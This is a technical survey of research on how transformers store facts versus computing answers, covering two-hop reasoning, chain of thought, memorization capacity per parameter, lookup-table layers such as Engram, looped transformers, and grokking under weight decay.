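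Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this with invented facts. They created 2,000 entities and gave each 20 random relations to others, making 40,000 facts. Following one relation and then another gives about 800,000 two-hop questions. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on the answers to some of the two-hop questions. In one experiment, those questions drew on only 38,000 of the facts, with 7.2 questions per fact. The other 2,000 facts appeared in training only as single facts.

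After 14,000 training steps, the network had learned over 99% of its training examples but answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about the 38,000 facts. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. On questions that combined the other 2,000 facts, it still scored zero after two million steps, although it had learned each of those facts individually.

To see why, Wang and colleagues replaced individual internal states with states from other questions and checked whether the prediction changed. The lower layers look up the first fact, and the name of the entity that links the two facts is available by layer 5. The upper layers then use that name to look up the second fact, so they need their own copy of every fact that serves as a second step. Training never required the network to use the 2,000 separate facts as second steps, so the upper layers had no copies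 of them.

Two copies of the 38,000 facts make at most 76,000 stored items. Storing each training example separately would take about 312,000, and a complete table of two-hop answers about 800,000. The second copy only makes the same facts available at a later step. Adding ordinary layers would not remove the need for it, because each layer has its own weights. Wang and colleagues suggest letting layers share what they store. A network can do this by running the same layers more than once, as in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026).

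Johnston, Sanz and Belrose reached a similar conclusion in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) by measuring how many two-hop answers transformers of different sizes could learn, without examining individual layers. The results were consistent with a network learning each fact twice when it answered directly, and once when it wrote out the intermediate step. They could not confirm the duplication by training probes to find the two copies inside the network, so their evidence for it is indirect. They also found conditions in which very small models memorized the two-hop answers one by one, even though combining facts would have given better results.

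*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found a transition between the two lookups at layer 5 of its model. But training may produce arrangements other than the two-copy one. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a network can learn to answer new two-hop questions without a circuit that finds the intermediate entity first.

Duplicate storage can't explain every failure on two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions whose facts were all in the prompt, so the models did not have to store them. Each prompt listed three people's birth years, stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and ended with a question about the birth year of one of those other people. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat random guessing among the three years. Sanford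 and colleagues' construction suggests that two hops need only about three layers, so a suitable circuit would have fit in these models, but they had probably not learned one.

### Chain of thought

A language model can avoid the second copy by writing "Michelle Obama" before it gives the year. The next forward pass then starts with the name in the prompt, so the early layers can look up the birth year from the only copy. Writing out intermediate steps like this, called chain of thought, adds online time but no stored space. In the shuffling example, a model could write the ace's new position after each shuffle, using the same ten-entry rule 100 times.

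Writing a few intermediate tokens doesn't add much power for long problems. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer that writes only about log n intermediate tokens is still limited to TC0, although one with about log n layers can follow any automaton. A one-layer transformer can solve Chen and colleagues' task with very few parameters if it writes L intermediate steps. Sanford and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to follow k hops through a long text, unless the transformer is very large. Following 16 hops this way takes at least 16 tokens in sequence, while a six-layer transformer can do it in a single pass. A chain of thought can therefore be slower than a deeper network if the problem has a good parallel solution.

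With enough tokens, a transformer can carry out any computation. In the standard proofs, it simulates a Turing machine, writing one token for every step. This is inefficient because a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach a stored value, so an algorithm that takes t steps on an ordinary computer can take about t² tokens.

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proved that a transformer can imitate an ordinary computer directly. Whenever the program changes a value in memory, the transformer writes the address and the new value into its chain of thought. To read from an address, it uses attention to find the most recent entry for that address. The written text serves as the computer's memory, so a chain of thought provides working space as well as time.

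For a program that runs for t steps on an input of n items, the method takes about t × log²(n + t) tokens, or t × log(n + t) if the program doesn't multiply or divide. Sorting a million numbers takes about 20 million steps. Ignoring constants, the method needs about 500 million tokens to do this, while imitating a Turing machine needs 400 trillion. With ordinary tokens, no method that writes out every value can do much better, because a 24-bit value takes about 24 tokens from a fixed alphabet.

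Li and colleagues proved this for three designs, all with a fixed number of layers. In the first, numbers have fixed precision and the width grows as log²(n + t), so longer computations need new parameters. The other two keep the width fixed. One passes lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of tokens, and the other adds a recurrent layer to a transformer that writes ordinary tokens. In both, a single set of weights can run the program on inputs of any length, so stored space stays constant while online time grows nearly as it would on an ordinary computer. All three designs use an idealized form of attention that selects only the best-matching tokens, and the proofs do not show that training would find the right weights.

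## What stored items cost a network

A printed telephone directory can grow much longer without becoming much slower to use. Someone looking for a name can open it in the middle, rule out the half that can't contain the name, and repeat with the other half until only one entry is left to read. This takes about 17 steps for 90,000 subscribers, and only three or four more for a directory ten times as long.

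A dense network uses all its parameters on every input, so it performs essentially as many operations as it has weights, as Koyuncu (2023) notes in *Memorization Capacity of Neural Networks with Conditional Computation*. At 2 bits per parameter, a rate that several experiments support, a dense network would need 700,000 parameters to store the directory's 1.4 million bits, and it would multiply by all of them to produce a single telephone number. With ten times as many subscribers, each answer would take at least ten times as many multiplications.

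Storing more in a dense network increases the work per input, whereas storing more in a rainbow table reduces the work per question. Parallel hardware can keep some of the extra work from adding to the running time, but the network still performs the additional operations on every input, including inputs unrelated to the additional items.

### How many parameters N items need

The counting argument for programs and circuits also applies to networks. If a network can store any set of yes-or-no answers to N inputs, its parameters must hold at least N bits in total. Fewer than N parameters can hold that many bits, because a single parameter can hold more than one.

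Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that about √N parameters can be enough to memorize N inputs and their answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network is only 12 units wide but very deep. It first converts each input to a single number, keeping different inputs at least 2 apart. The designer sorts these N numbers, divides them into about √N groups, and stores each group as two long numbers. The first contains the digits of all the group's inputs, one after another, and the second contains their answers in the same order. Given an input, the network finds the right group and reads its two long numbers a few digits at a time. When it finds the digits that match the input, it outputs the answer stored at the same position in the second number.

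The network is a lookup table written into the digits of its weights. For a million items, it uses about 1,000 groups of 1,000 items and stores each group in one long number of at least 1,000 bits, so the total is still about a million bits. The construction reduces the number of parameters but not the storage, and it needs about 1,000 layers to read the digits.

With fewer layers, the network needs more parameters. For a depth of L, Vardi and colleagues divide the items among N/L² narrow networks that run side by side, each storing L² items. This takes about N/L parameters in total. For a million items with yes-or-no answers, again leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

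| Layers | Parameters | Bits in each parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Up to logarithmic factors, no ReLU network of the same depth can memorize the inputs with fewer parameters. The construction also requires that the inputs not be too close together. Without that condition, memorizing some sets of N inputs takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters.

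Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that transformers, too, can store one answer for each of N texts with about √N parameters, and that no transformer can do so with substantially fewer. In their construction, a small network turns each token into a number, a single attention layer averages the numbers, and a deep network like that of Vardi and colleagues uses the average to look up the answer. The numbers are chosen so that different texts have different averages. The length of the texts hardly affects the number of parameters, because the same small network processes every token. Storing a separate answer for every token takes about √(nN) parameters for texts of n tokens, although the proof that this many are necessary covers only a simplified form of attention.

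Real networks can't use this method to save many parameters, because their parameters usually have only 8, 16 or 32 bits. With 32-bit parameters, storing N yes-or-no answers takes at least about N/32 parameters, however deep the network is. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) proves that when precision is fixed, the number of parameters a transformer needs for some sets of N items is proportional to N, even if it writes out intermediate steps (chain of thought). This result is consistent with the proofs that chain of thought can carry out any computation, because those proofs concern problems with a known algorithm, and when the items are recorded facts there is no algorithm for the intermediate steps to follow.

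### Using part of a network

A sparse network uses only a selected part of its parameters on each input. Koyuncu proved that such a network can recall any of n stored items with about log n operations, and that this is the best possible rate. Ignoring constants, a million items would take about 20 operations, compared with about 1,000 for a dense network of the √N design.

Koyuncu's network is a tree. At each branching point, it compares an intermediate value with a constant and then runs only the part of the network on the chosen side. This saves operations but not storage, because the tree must have nearly as many branches as there are items.

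Koyuncu also shows how to convert an existing dense network into a sparse one. In a ReLU network, many units output zero for any given input, and weights attached only to zeros don't affect the result. The sparse version checks which units are active and skips the unused weights. For an input of p numbers, it needs at most p + 4w operations, where w is the number of weights used for that input. It gives the same answers as the original on every stored item.

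### Two bits per parameter

These theorems describe what a designer could write into a network's weights, but training may store much less. In the part of *Physics of Language Models* on knowledge capacity, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on artificial facts whose information content they could calculate. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even when they rounded each parameter to 8 bits, so at least three quarters of the available bits held no facts. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

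A network reaches that rate only after training on each fact about 1,000 times. After 100 times, it stores about 1 bit per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a similar figure of 3.6 bits per parameter from John Morris and colleagues, whose models began to generalize once their capacity was full. It also cites an estimate by Xingyu Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

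All these studies imply that the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of facts. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. In its experiments, the width a transformer needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

### The Purdue experiments

Each fact in the Purdue experiments linked a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". A one-layer network received the subject and relation and had to predict the object. The objects were random, so the network could not infer one fact from another. The datasets used three relations and ranged from 45 facts about 15 entities to 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities.

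For each dataset, Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest width that let the network learn every fact. Width here means how many numbers the network keeps for each token. A network passed if it got all the facts right for 50 training steps in a row within 40,000 steps. Every step used the entire dataset. An automatic search tried 60 combinations of training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules, with three random starting points for each combination.

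The required width rose from about 3 for the smallest dataset to 19 for the largest, closely following the formula

width = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For large N, doubling the number of facts adds about two to the width. For datasets of up to 6,240 facts, a power law fit acceptably too, but the larger datasets ruled it out.

The formula leaves out most of the network's parameters. At a width of 19, the layer has only 4,617 parameters. The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, since choosing one of 16,640 objects takes 14 bits. Storing them all in the layer would require about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which stores 19 numbers for each entity and relation, or about 316,000 numbers. Basareh and colleagues count every parameter and report between 2.04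 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

The network also uses the embedding table to choose its output, by comparing its final result with the entry for every possible token. The computation per answer therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of entities, even though the layer stays small.

In another experiment, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but replaced 9,216 entities and one relation with 96 entities and 96 relations. This shrank the embedding table from 9,217 rows to 192, and the required width rose from 6 to 45 because the layer had to store the information that no longer fit in the table. Counting all parameters, the network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large table and 1.8 with the small one.

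### Depth and related facts

Basareh and colleagues also kept the width at 8 and varied the number of layers.

| Layers | Most facts learned | Bits per parameter, counting all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,580 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3,290 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4,850 | 1.9 |

Networks with 16 times as many layers stored less than seven times as many facts. But the last column, calculated from the counts of facts and parameters, changes little. Each new layer adds only 872 parameters, while the embedding table grows with the number of entities, so 16 times as many layers means only about nine times as many parameters in total. The trained networks show no sign of the savings that depth allows in theory, where extra layers read long strings of digits out of each weight. More training might change this somewhat, because the deeper networks used most of the 40,000 steps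 before they succeeded and more often reached perfect accuracy without maintaining it.

In another dataset, one third of the facts followed from the others. For example, the three relations could be "mother", "employer" and "mother's employer", with random answers for the first two. From 360 facts upward, networks needed less width for this dataset than for one of the same size with unrelated facts. The same was true of symmetric relations such as "sibling", where each fact implies another. Networks can therefore save space on facts that follow from other stored facts. However, the networks were tested only on facts from their training data. The smaller width shows that they found a shorter way to store those facts, but they may not have learned a rule that would work for new people.

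Basareh and colleagues attribute their disagreement with earlier work to how the networks were trained. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as some earlier studies had, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75, and the related facts no longer took less width than unrelated ones. Training on random samples of the facts also raised the required width, because an unlucky sample could undo much of the network's progress. They trained their networks on each fact up to 40,000 times, compared with 1,000 in Allen-Zhu and Li's work.

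The apparent conflict with a fixed number of bits per parameter comes mainly from leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count, though careful training explains why Basareh and colleagues' layers could be so small. Earlier studies used a fixed vocabulary and spelled out each name with several tokens, so their embedding tables did not grow with the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether width still grows logarithmically when the embedding table has a fixed size.

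### Experts and memory layers

If capacity is about 2 bits per parameter, a network needs more parameters to store more facts, but it doesn't have to use all of them on every token. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to avoid this. Most current large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A memory layer contains a large store of numbered entries and reads only the few that best match the network's current state. Other systems keep the store outside the network, as text that operators can edit.

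Cheng and colleagues, from DeepSeek and Peking University, compared a dense network of 4.1 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts network of 26.7 billion. Both use 3.8 billion parameters per token. For each token, every layer of the larger network runs two fixed experts and six chosen from another 72. After the same amount of training, the larger network answered 48.8% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 33.0% for the dense network. It also did better on competition mathematics, with 28.3% compared with 15.2%, so the additional parameters did more than store facts.

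An expert is still a small program, and the network can't select one until the router has run. Cheng and colleagues argue that this computation is wasteful for fixed phrases and names. A transformer processes "Diana, Princess of Wales" as several tokens and has to combine them over several layers. They reproduce an earlier analysis of one model, which at the word "Wales" represents only a country in its first three layers, a royal title by layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself at layer 6. In their view, the model rebuilds an entry of a fixed table each time the name appears.

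### Engram

The alternative, Engram, adds a real lookup table to the network. At each token, it looks up the last two tokens and the last three. It first merges variants of the same word, such as capitalized and lowercase versions, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. That still leaves about 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, far too many to give each its own row.

Engram therefore uses hashing, in which a simple formula turns each sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same number, so Engram uses eight different formulas to look up eight rows for the pair and eight for the triple, each in a separate table. Two sequences are unlikely to share all their rows. Each row is a short list of numbers, and Engram joins the 16 lists into one. Training sets the contents of the tables, but the formulas stay fixed.

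The retrieved list depends only on the last few tokens, so it may be wrong for the context. A phrase can have two meanings, or the rows may contain traces of other phrases. Engram handles this by multiplying the retrieved list by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It sets the gate by comparing the list with the network's current state, which already reflects the earlier text. If they don't match, the gate moves toward zero and the network mostly ignores the list. Cheng and colleagues found high gate values at the ends of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

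Engram reads the same number of rows whatever the size of its table. Which rows it reads depends only on the text, so the computer can fetch them before the network needs them. In one test, Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory, outside the graphics processor. The table slowed a network of 8 billion parameters by only 2.8%.

Engram's tables supply information about short phrases, not finished answers to prompts. The rest of the network uses this information, much as long multiplication uses the 100-entry table.

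### Dividing parameters between experts and tables

Cheng and colleagues next asked how many parameters to give to tables. They fixed both the total number of parameters and the number used per token, then divided the parameters that a given token doesn't use between experts and tables. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual next token.

As tables received a larger share of the spare parameters, the loss first fell and then rose. In a network of 9.9 billion parameters, it was 1.7248 when all the spare parameters went to experts and 1.7109 when about 20% went to tables. The best share for tables was between 20% and 25% in networks of two sizes. Even with about 60% of the spare parameters in tables, the networks did about as well as with none. Beyond that, having fewer experts hurt more than the tables helped, and Cheng and colleagues conclude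 that memory can't replace computation there. The improvement at the best point is small, with the model giving the correct next token about 1.4% more probability on average.

A table can grow while the rest of the network stays fixed. In one experiment, the loss fell steadily along a power law as the table grew from about 258,000 rows to 10 million, with no additional computation per token.

They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each. One replaced 17 of the 72 experts in each layer with tables totalling 5.7 billion parameters, and another enlarged the tables to 18.5 billion. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

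| Test | Experts only, 26.7 billion | Experts and tables, 26.7 billion | Larger tables, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Facts about named entities (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

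The lookup table improved scores on BBH more than on either test of factual recall, though one might expect it to help most with facts. This fits the capacity measurements, since the first two models have the same number of parameters and should be able to store about the same number of facts. The largest model has nearly 50% more parameters, but it scored only slightly higher on factual recall. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it needed more training, because its lead in training loss was still growing at the end.

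### Why a table might help with reasoning

Cheng and colleagues propose that lookup frees the early layers. If a table identifies Diana at layer 2, the network can use the next few layers for something else. They tested this in several ways.

One test applied the network's final output step to the state after each layer, which shows what the network would predict if it stopped there. With tables, these predictions came close to the final prediction sooner, and the difference was greatest in the early layers. Another test compared the internal states of the two 26.7-billion-parameter models. The states at layer 5 of the model with tables most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without them.

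In a smaller network of 12 layers, a single table worked best at layer 2, with a loss of 1.770, and helped less the deeper it was. Layer 1 was also worse than layer 2, probably because the gate needs one round of attention to take the context into account. Dividing the same parameters between layers 2 and 6 gave a slightly better loss of 1.768.

With its tables switched off, a trained model kept only 29% of its performance on TriviaQA, but 93% on a reading test in which the answers are in the text. Most of its factual knowledge therefore depended on the tables. But the model with only experts had answered nearly as many trivia questions as the intact model with tables, so training appears to have moved facts into the tables rather than added many new ones. The test may exaggerate the dependence on the tables, because the network had never learned to work without them.

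These results are good evidence that the network recognizes phrases earlier, but less direct evidence that it uses the freed layers for reasoning. Similar internal states don't show what the later layers do, and the higher reasoning scores could have other causes, such as having more attention available for distant text. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97.0% on a test that required finding several items in a long document. Engram also adds no layers, so at best it lets a network make better use of the ones it has.

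### Repeating layers

A looped model makes the opposite change by running the same layers several times. Each extra pass adds sequential steps and operations but no parameters.

| Change | Parameters | Operations per token | Sequential steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider dense layers | More | More | Same |
| More dense layers | More | More | More |
| More experts or larger tables | More | About the same | Same |
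| More passes through the same layers | Same | More | More |

Looping suits processes that apply the same rule many times, such as the card shuffles, and it lets a network answer two-hop questions without storing a second copy of the facts. But it cannot increase the number of bits the parameters hold. Larger tables can store more facts but don't add steps for combining them.

A looped network may also need more working space. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a single transformer layer with 3.2 million parameters to solve very hard Sudoku puzzles, running it up to 18 times per puzzle. Using a separate layer for each step would take about 18 times as many parameters. The network solved 2.5% of the puzzles without extra tokens for working space and 57.4% with eight of them. Other looped designs solve Sudoku without such tokens.

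Extra tokens used as working space could also replace some passes. In runs with a small penalty for each pass, the network used an average of 11.6 passes with eight extra tokens and 10.3 with 32, while accuracy stayed at about 57%. This did not reduce the total work, because each pass processed more tokens. The comparison comes from one training run per setting.

These results used 3.8 million training puzzles. When Sapunov trained the network on only 1,000 puzzles and altered versions of them, it solved essentially all the training puzzles but at most 8% of new ones. A network with few parameters and many steps can therefore still memorize its training examples instead of learning a general method. Another looped model, with 7 million parameters, solved 87.4% of new puzzles under the same conditions.

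## Whether training favours tables

Transformers usually have the opposite shape to Sapunov's looped network, with few layers and very many parameters. One argument predicts that this shape pushes them toward lookup tables. It has four premises:

1. A forward pass has a fixed number of sequential steps.
2. Some tasks need more steps than that.
3. Extra width can make up for the missing depth.
4. When parameters are plentiful, training takes the wide, table-like solution.

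The assumption of fixed depth holds for one pass through an ordinary transformer, but not when a model writes out intermediate steps or runs the same layers repeatedly.

Some tasks probably do need more steps than a model has layers, but usually only when the input is long, as in tracking the order of five cards through a long series of shuffles. Existing models have enough layers for inputs of moderate length, and some tasks, such as parity, need only a fixed number of layers at any input length.

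Width can always replace depth, but a wide network doesn't have to use a table. It can compute parity, for example, by counting the 1s. When only a table would work, it is often too large to build. The table for 100 shuffles would have 10³⁰ entries. This weakens the argument that networks learn tables when they have too few layers, because the tasks that need more layers than a network has also tend to need tables that no network could store. When there are few possible inputs, a table is small enough to store, but a few layers are often enough to compute the answer.

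A network also doesn't have to be wide to store a table. The one that Vardi and colleagues designed to store a million items in the digits of its weights is 12 units wide and about 1,000 layers deep. Some rules, however, do require a wider network. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed width there are yes-or-no tasks on which networks no wider than that can fit all their training examples but get at most 51% of new cases right.

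### What training charges for

Whether training produces a table depends on what it charges for. Besides reducing errors, most training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, training minimizes

prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the decay. Doubling a weight quadruples its charge. The formula contains no charge for sequential steps. Every layer runs on every input, so a method that uses 12 layers of a 12-layer network costs no more time than one that uses two. The number of layers limits the steps a method can take, but steps within that limit are free.

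Tables have two disadvantages. Each additional item takes up some of the network's weight capacity, whereas a rule that already covers the item needs no change. And training can fill in only the entries that appear in the data. A million training sequences of 100 binary symbols make up less than one in 10²⁴ of the possible sequences, so a table of them would almost never contain a new sequence.

However, networks can often learn tables quickly. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger transformers memorize random binary sequences faster than smaller ones. It attributes this to general-purpose attention patterns that make each training update better at storing a sequence. Random sequences have no rule to learn, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger networks also tend to learn a table when they could learn a rule instead.

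### Limits on running time

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a model that itself runs a search, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the best. Training can find good actions in advance and leave the model with finely tuned rules, or the model can search for them each time it receives an input. They argued that penalizing a model's running time favors precomputed rules, because searching takes time, while penalizing its description length favors search. For example, a program that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of the turns through one long maze.

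They illustrated the choice with a simple formula. Suppose a model will face N kinds of situation, each of which requires different behavior. Training has a total effort P to spend, and giving the model the ability to do x units of search takes f(x) of it. The rest goes into rules, divided among the N situations. The total effort that benefits each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, let P be 1,000 and let each unit of search ability take 10 units of training. With 5 situations, the total is 200 − x, so the best model does no search. With 20 situations, it is 50 + x/2, so the best model searches as much as it can. Search therefore beats precomputed rules only when the task is varied enough. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

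Their paper also gives reasons why the pressure toward precomputation might be weak. Varied tasks and a preference for short descriptions both favour search. A model that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute, and chain of thought has since given language models this ability.

A further reply is that ordinary training limits running time but doesn't penalize it, so it doesn't reward a network for finishing in fewer layers. Another is that precomputed rules are not necessarily tables. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules produce perfect play without listing the positions. Even if their argument is right, it predicts that shallow networks will rely on work done during training, which could produce either rules or tables.

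They also thought a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Ruoss and colleagues later trained a transformer that played chess well with almost no search outside the network, but it may do a shortened search within its layers.

### Addition on a clock

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers sometimes answer all their training examples correctly but fail on new ones, then suddenly succeed on the new ones after much more training. They called this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network.

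The task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113 like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them, or about 3,800. It had a single layer and, going by its dimensions, about 227,000 parameters. A table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter the network could have stored it five times over. If a shallow network with more than enough parameters tends to learn a table, this one should have learned one.

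For the first 1,400 passes through the data, training favoured a table. The network learned the training pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, it also correctly answered nearly all the pairs that were not in the training data.

By then the network was using trigonometry. It places each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. To add a and b, it combines these values using the identities

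cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single value of k separates the answers poorly, because the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

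The method still uses a small table. It stores five sines and five cosines for each of 113 numbers, or 1,130 values, while the full table has 12,769 entries.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so those other parts had been slightly harmful.

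They also repeated such tests throughout training. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, accuracy on the training pairs and on new pairs hardly changed. But the later in this period they removed the five frequencies, the worse the network did on its training pairs, so it was already relying less on its table. Accuracy on new pairs improved suddenly only when weight decay removed what was left of the table. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, their networks never switched away from the table.

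### Why the rule wins

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the switch by comparing how large the weights must be for each method. A network gives every possible answer a score, and its loss keeps falling as the correct answer's lead grows. Larger scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so weight decay favours the method that produces the same scores with smaller weights. A table needs more weight for every example it stores, while the weight the rule needs doesn't depend on the number of examples. Weight decay should therefore favour the table on small datasets and the rule on large ones, with a critical size in between.

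Networks trained on random answers had no rule to find, so they had to store a table. To produce the same scores, these networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew. Networks that used almost only the trigonometric rule needed weights of the same size regardless of the size of the dataset. The required weight size varied considerably between runs, and some tables needed smaller weights than the rule.

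The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, that a network that has learned the rule should go back to a table if it then trains on a dataset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they were perfect, then continued training on a small subset. Accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, even though the rule was already correct on every example in the subset. They called this ungrokking. The drop came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. They had predicted this because stronger decay penalizes both the rule and the table more.

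Near the critical size, the two methods should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of that size. At least six settled at partial success on new pairs, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes before improving further.

Ungrokking is good evidence that training can favour a table even when the network already has a rule. But only the amount of data changed, not the number of layers or parameters, and the table replaced the rule when it had few entries to store. The critical dataset size was below 1,500 pairs, or about 12% of the total.

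### Disputes about weight decay

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) treats such cases as a refutation. Its networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while the overall size of their weights kept rising. This shows that training can find the rule without a penalty on weights. It is weaker evidence against the comparison of how much weight the rule and the table need for a given score, because scores and weights can both keep growing when there is no weight decay.

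Experiments support a large role for weight decay but show that its strength matters. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained 12,000-parameter networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits, using 80 of the 100 possible pairs for training.

| Weight decay | Runs that learned the rule | Average best accuracy on the other 20 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
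| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

Most networks did not find the rule when weight decay was too weak, and they learned almost nothing when it was too strong. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) predicts the same pattern, since strong enough decay prevents a network from fitting even its training data.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks with the same weight decay switched when the overall size of their weights had fallen to between 48.7 and 49.1. This held across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to reach that point varied sevenfold. Networks with weaker decay switched while their weights were larger overall.

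The number of parameters seems to matter less than weight decay or the share of the data used for training. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that switched from memorizing to generalizing. Ten times as much weight decay cut the time to the switch by a factor of about 4.4, and the time depended even more steeply on the training share. Larger networks did not switch sooner. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites a similar finding by Manir and Rupa that regularization and optimization matter more than the network's design.

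Extreme width can still prevent the switch. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) notes that infinitely wide networks whose internal features stay fixed during training do not grok modular tasks. Such a network can only reweight the features it started with, so it cannot build the sines and cosines it needs. This is the clearest case of width blocking a rule, but infinite width is a mathematical limit. Nanda and colleagues' networks had 512 hidden units, and their features did change.

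### When capacity is full

A network with plenty of parameters relative to its training data might store that data rather than generalize from it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tested this with hundreds of transformers of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They separated the information a model stores about its particular training examples (unintended memorization) from the information it stores about the process that produced them (generalization). Models memorized more as the dataset grew, until they reached their capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. With larger datasets, they memorized less about the training examples and began to generalize.

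This comes closest to supporting the premise that having many parameters leads to tables. But a network does not always have to fill its capacity before it learns a rule. In the addition experiment, the answers to the 3,800 training pairs contain about 26,000 bits, or 3% of what the network's 227,000 parameters could hold at 3.6 bits each. Capacity varies between experiments, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter in its small transformers. Even at that rate, the addition network could have stored its training answers nearly seven times over.

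The two results probably differ because of the data and the training. One short rule gives every answer in modular addition, and Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 passes with strong weight decay. Ordinary text, by contrast, contains many facts, which no rule can replace.

Large language models have few parameters for the amount of text they train on. By Morris and colleagues' measure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it trains on a trillion tokens, that is about 0.03 bits per token, far too little to store all the text. It can still memorize passages that appear many times, because it needs to store each one only once.

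### Shortcuts that break

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds the shortcuts they had proved possible. They trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best networks exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences, which a table of the training sequences could not have achieved. More complicated automata needed more layers. However, training was unstable, and these figures come from the best of 20 runs.

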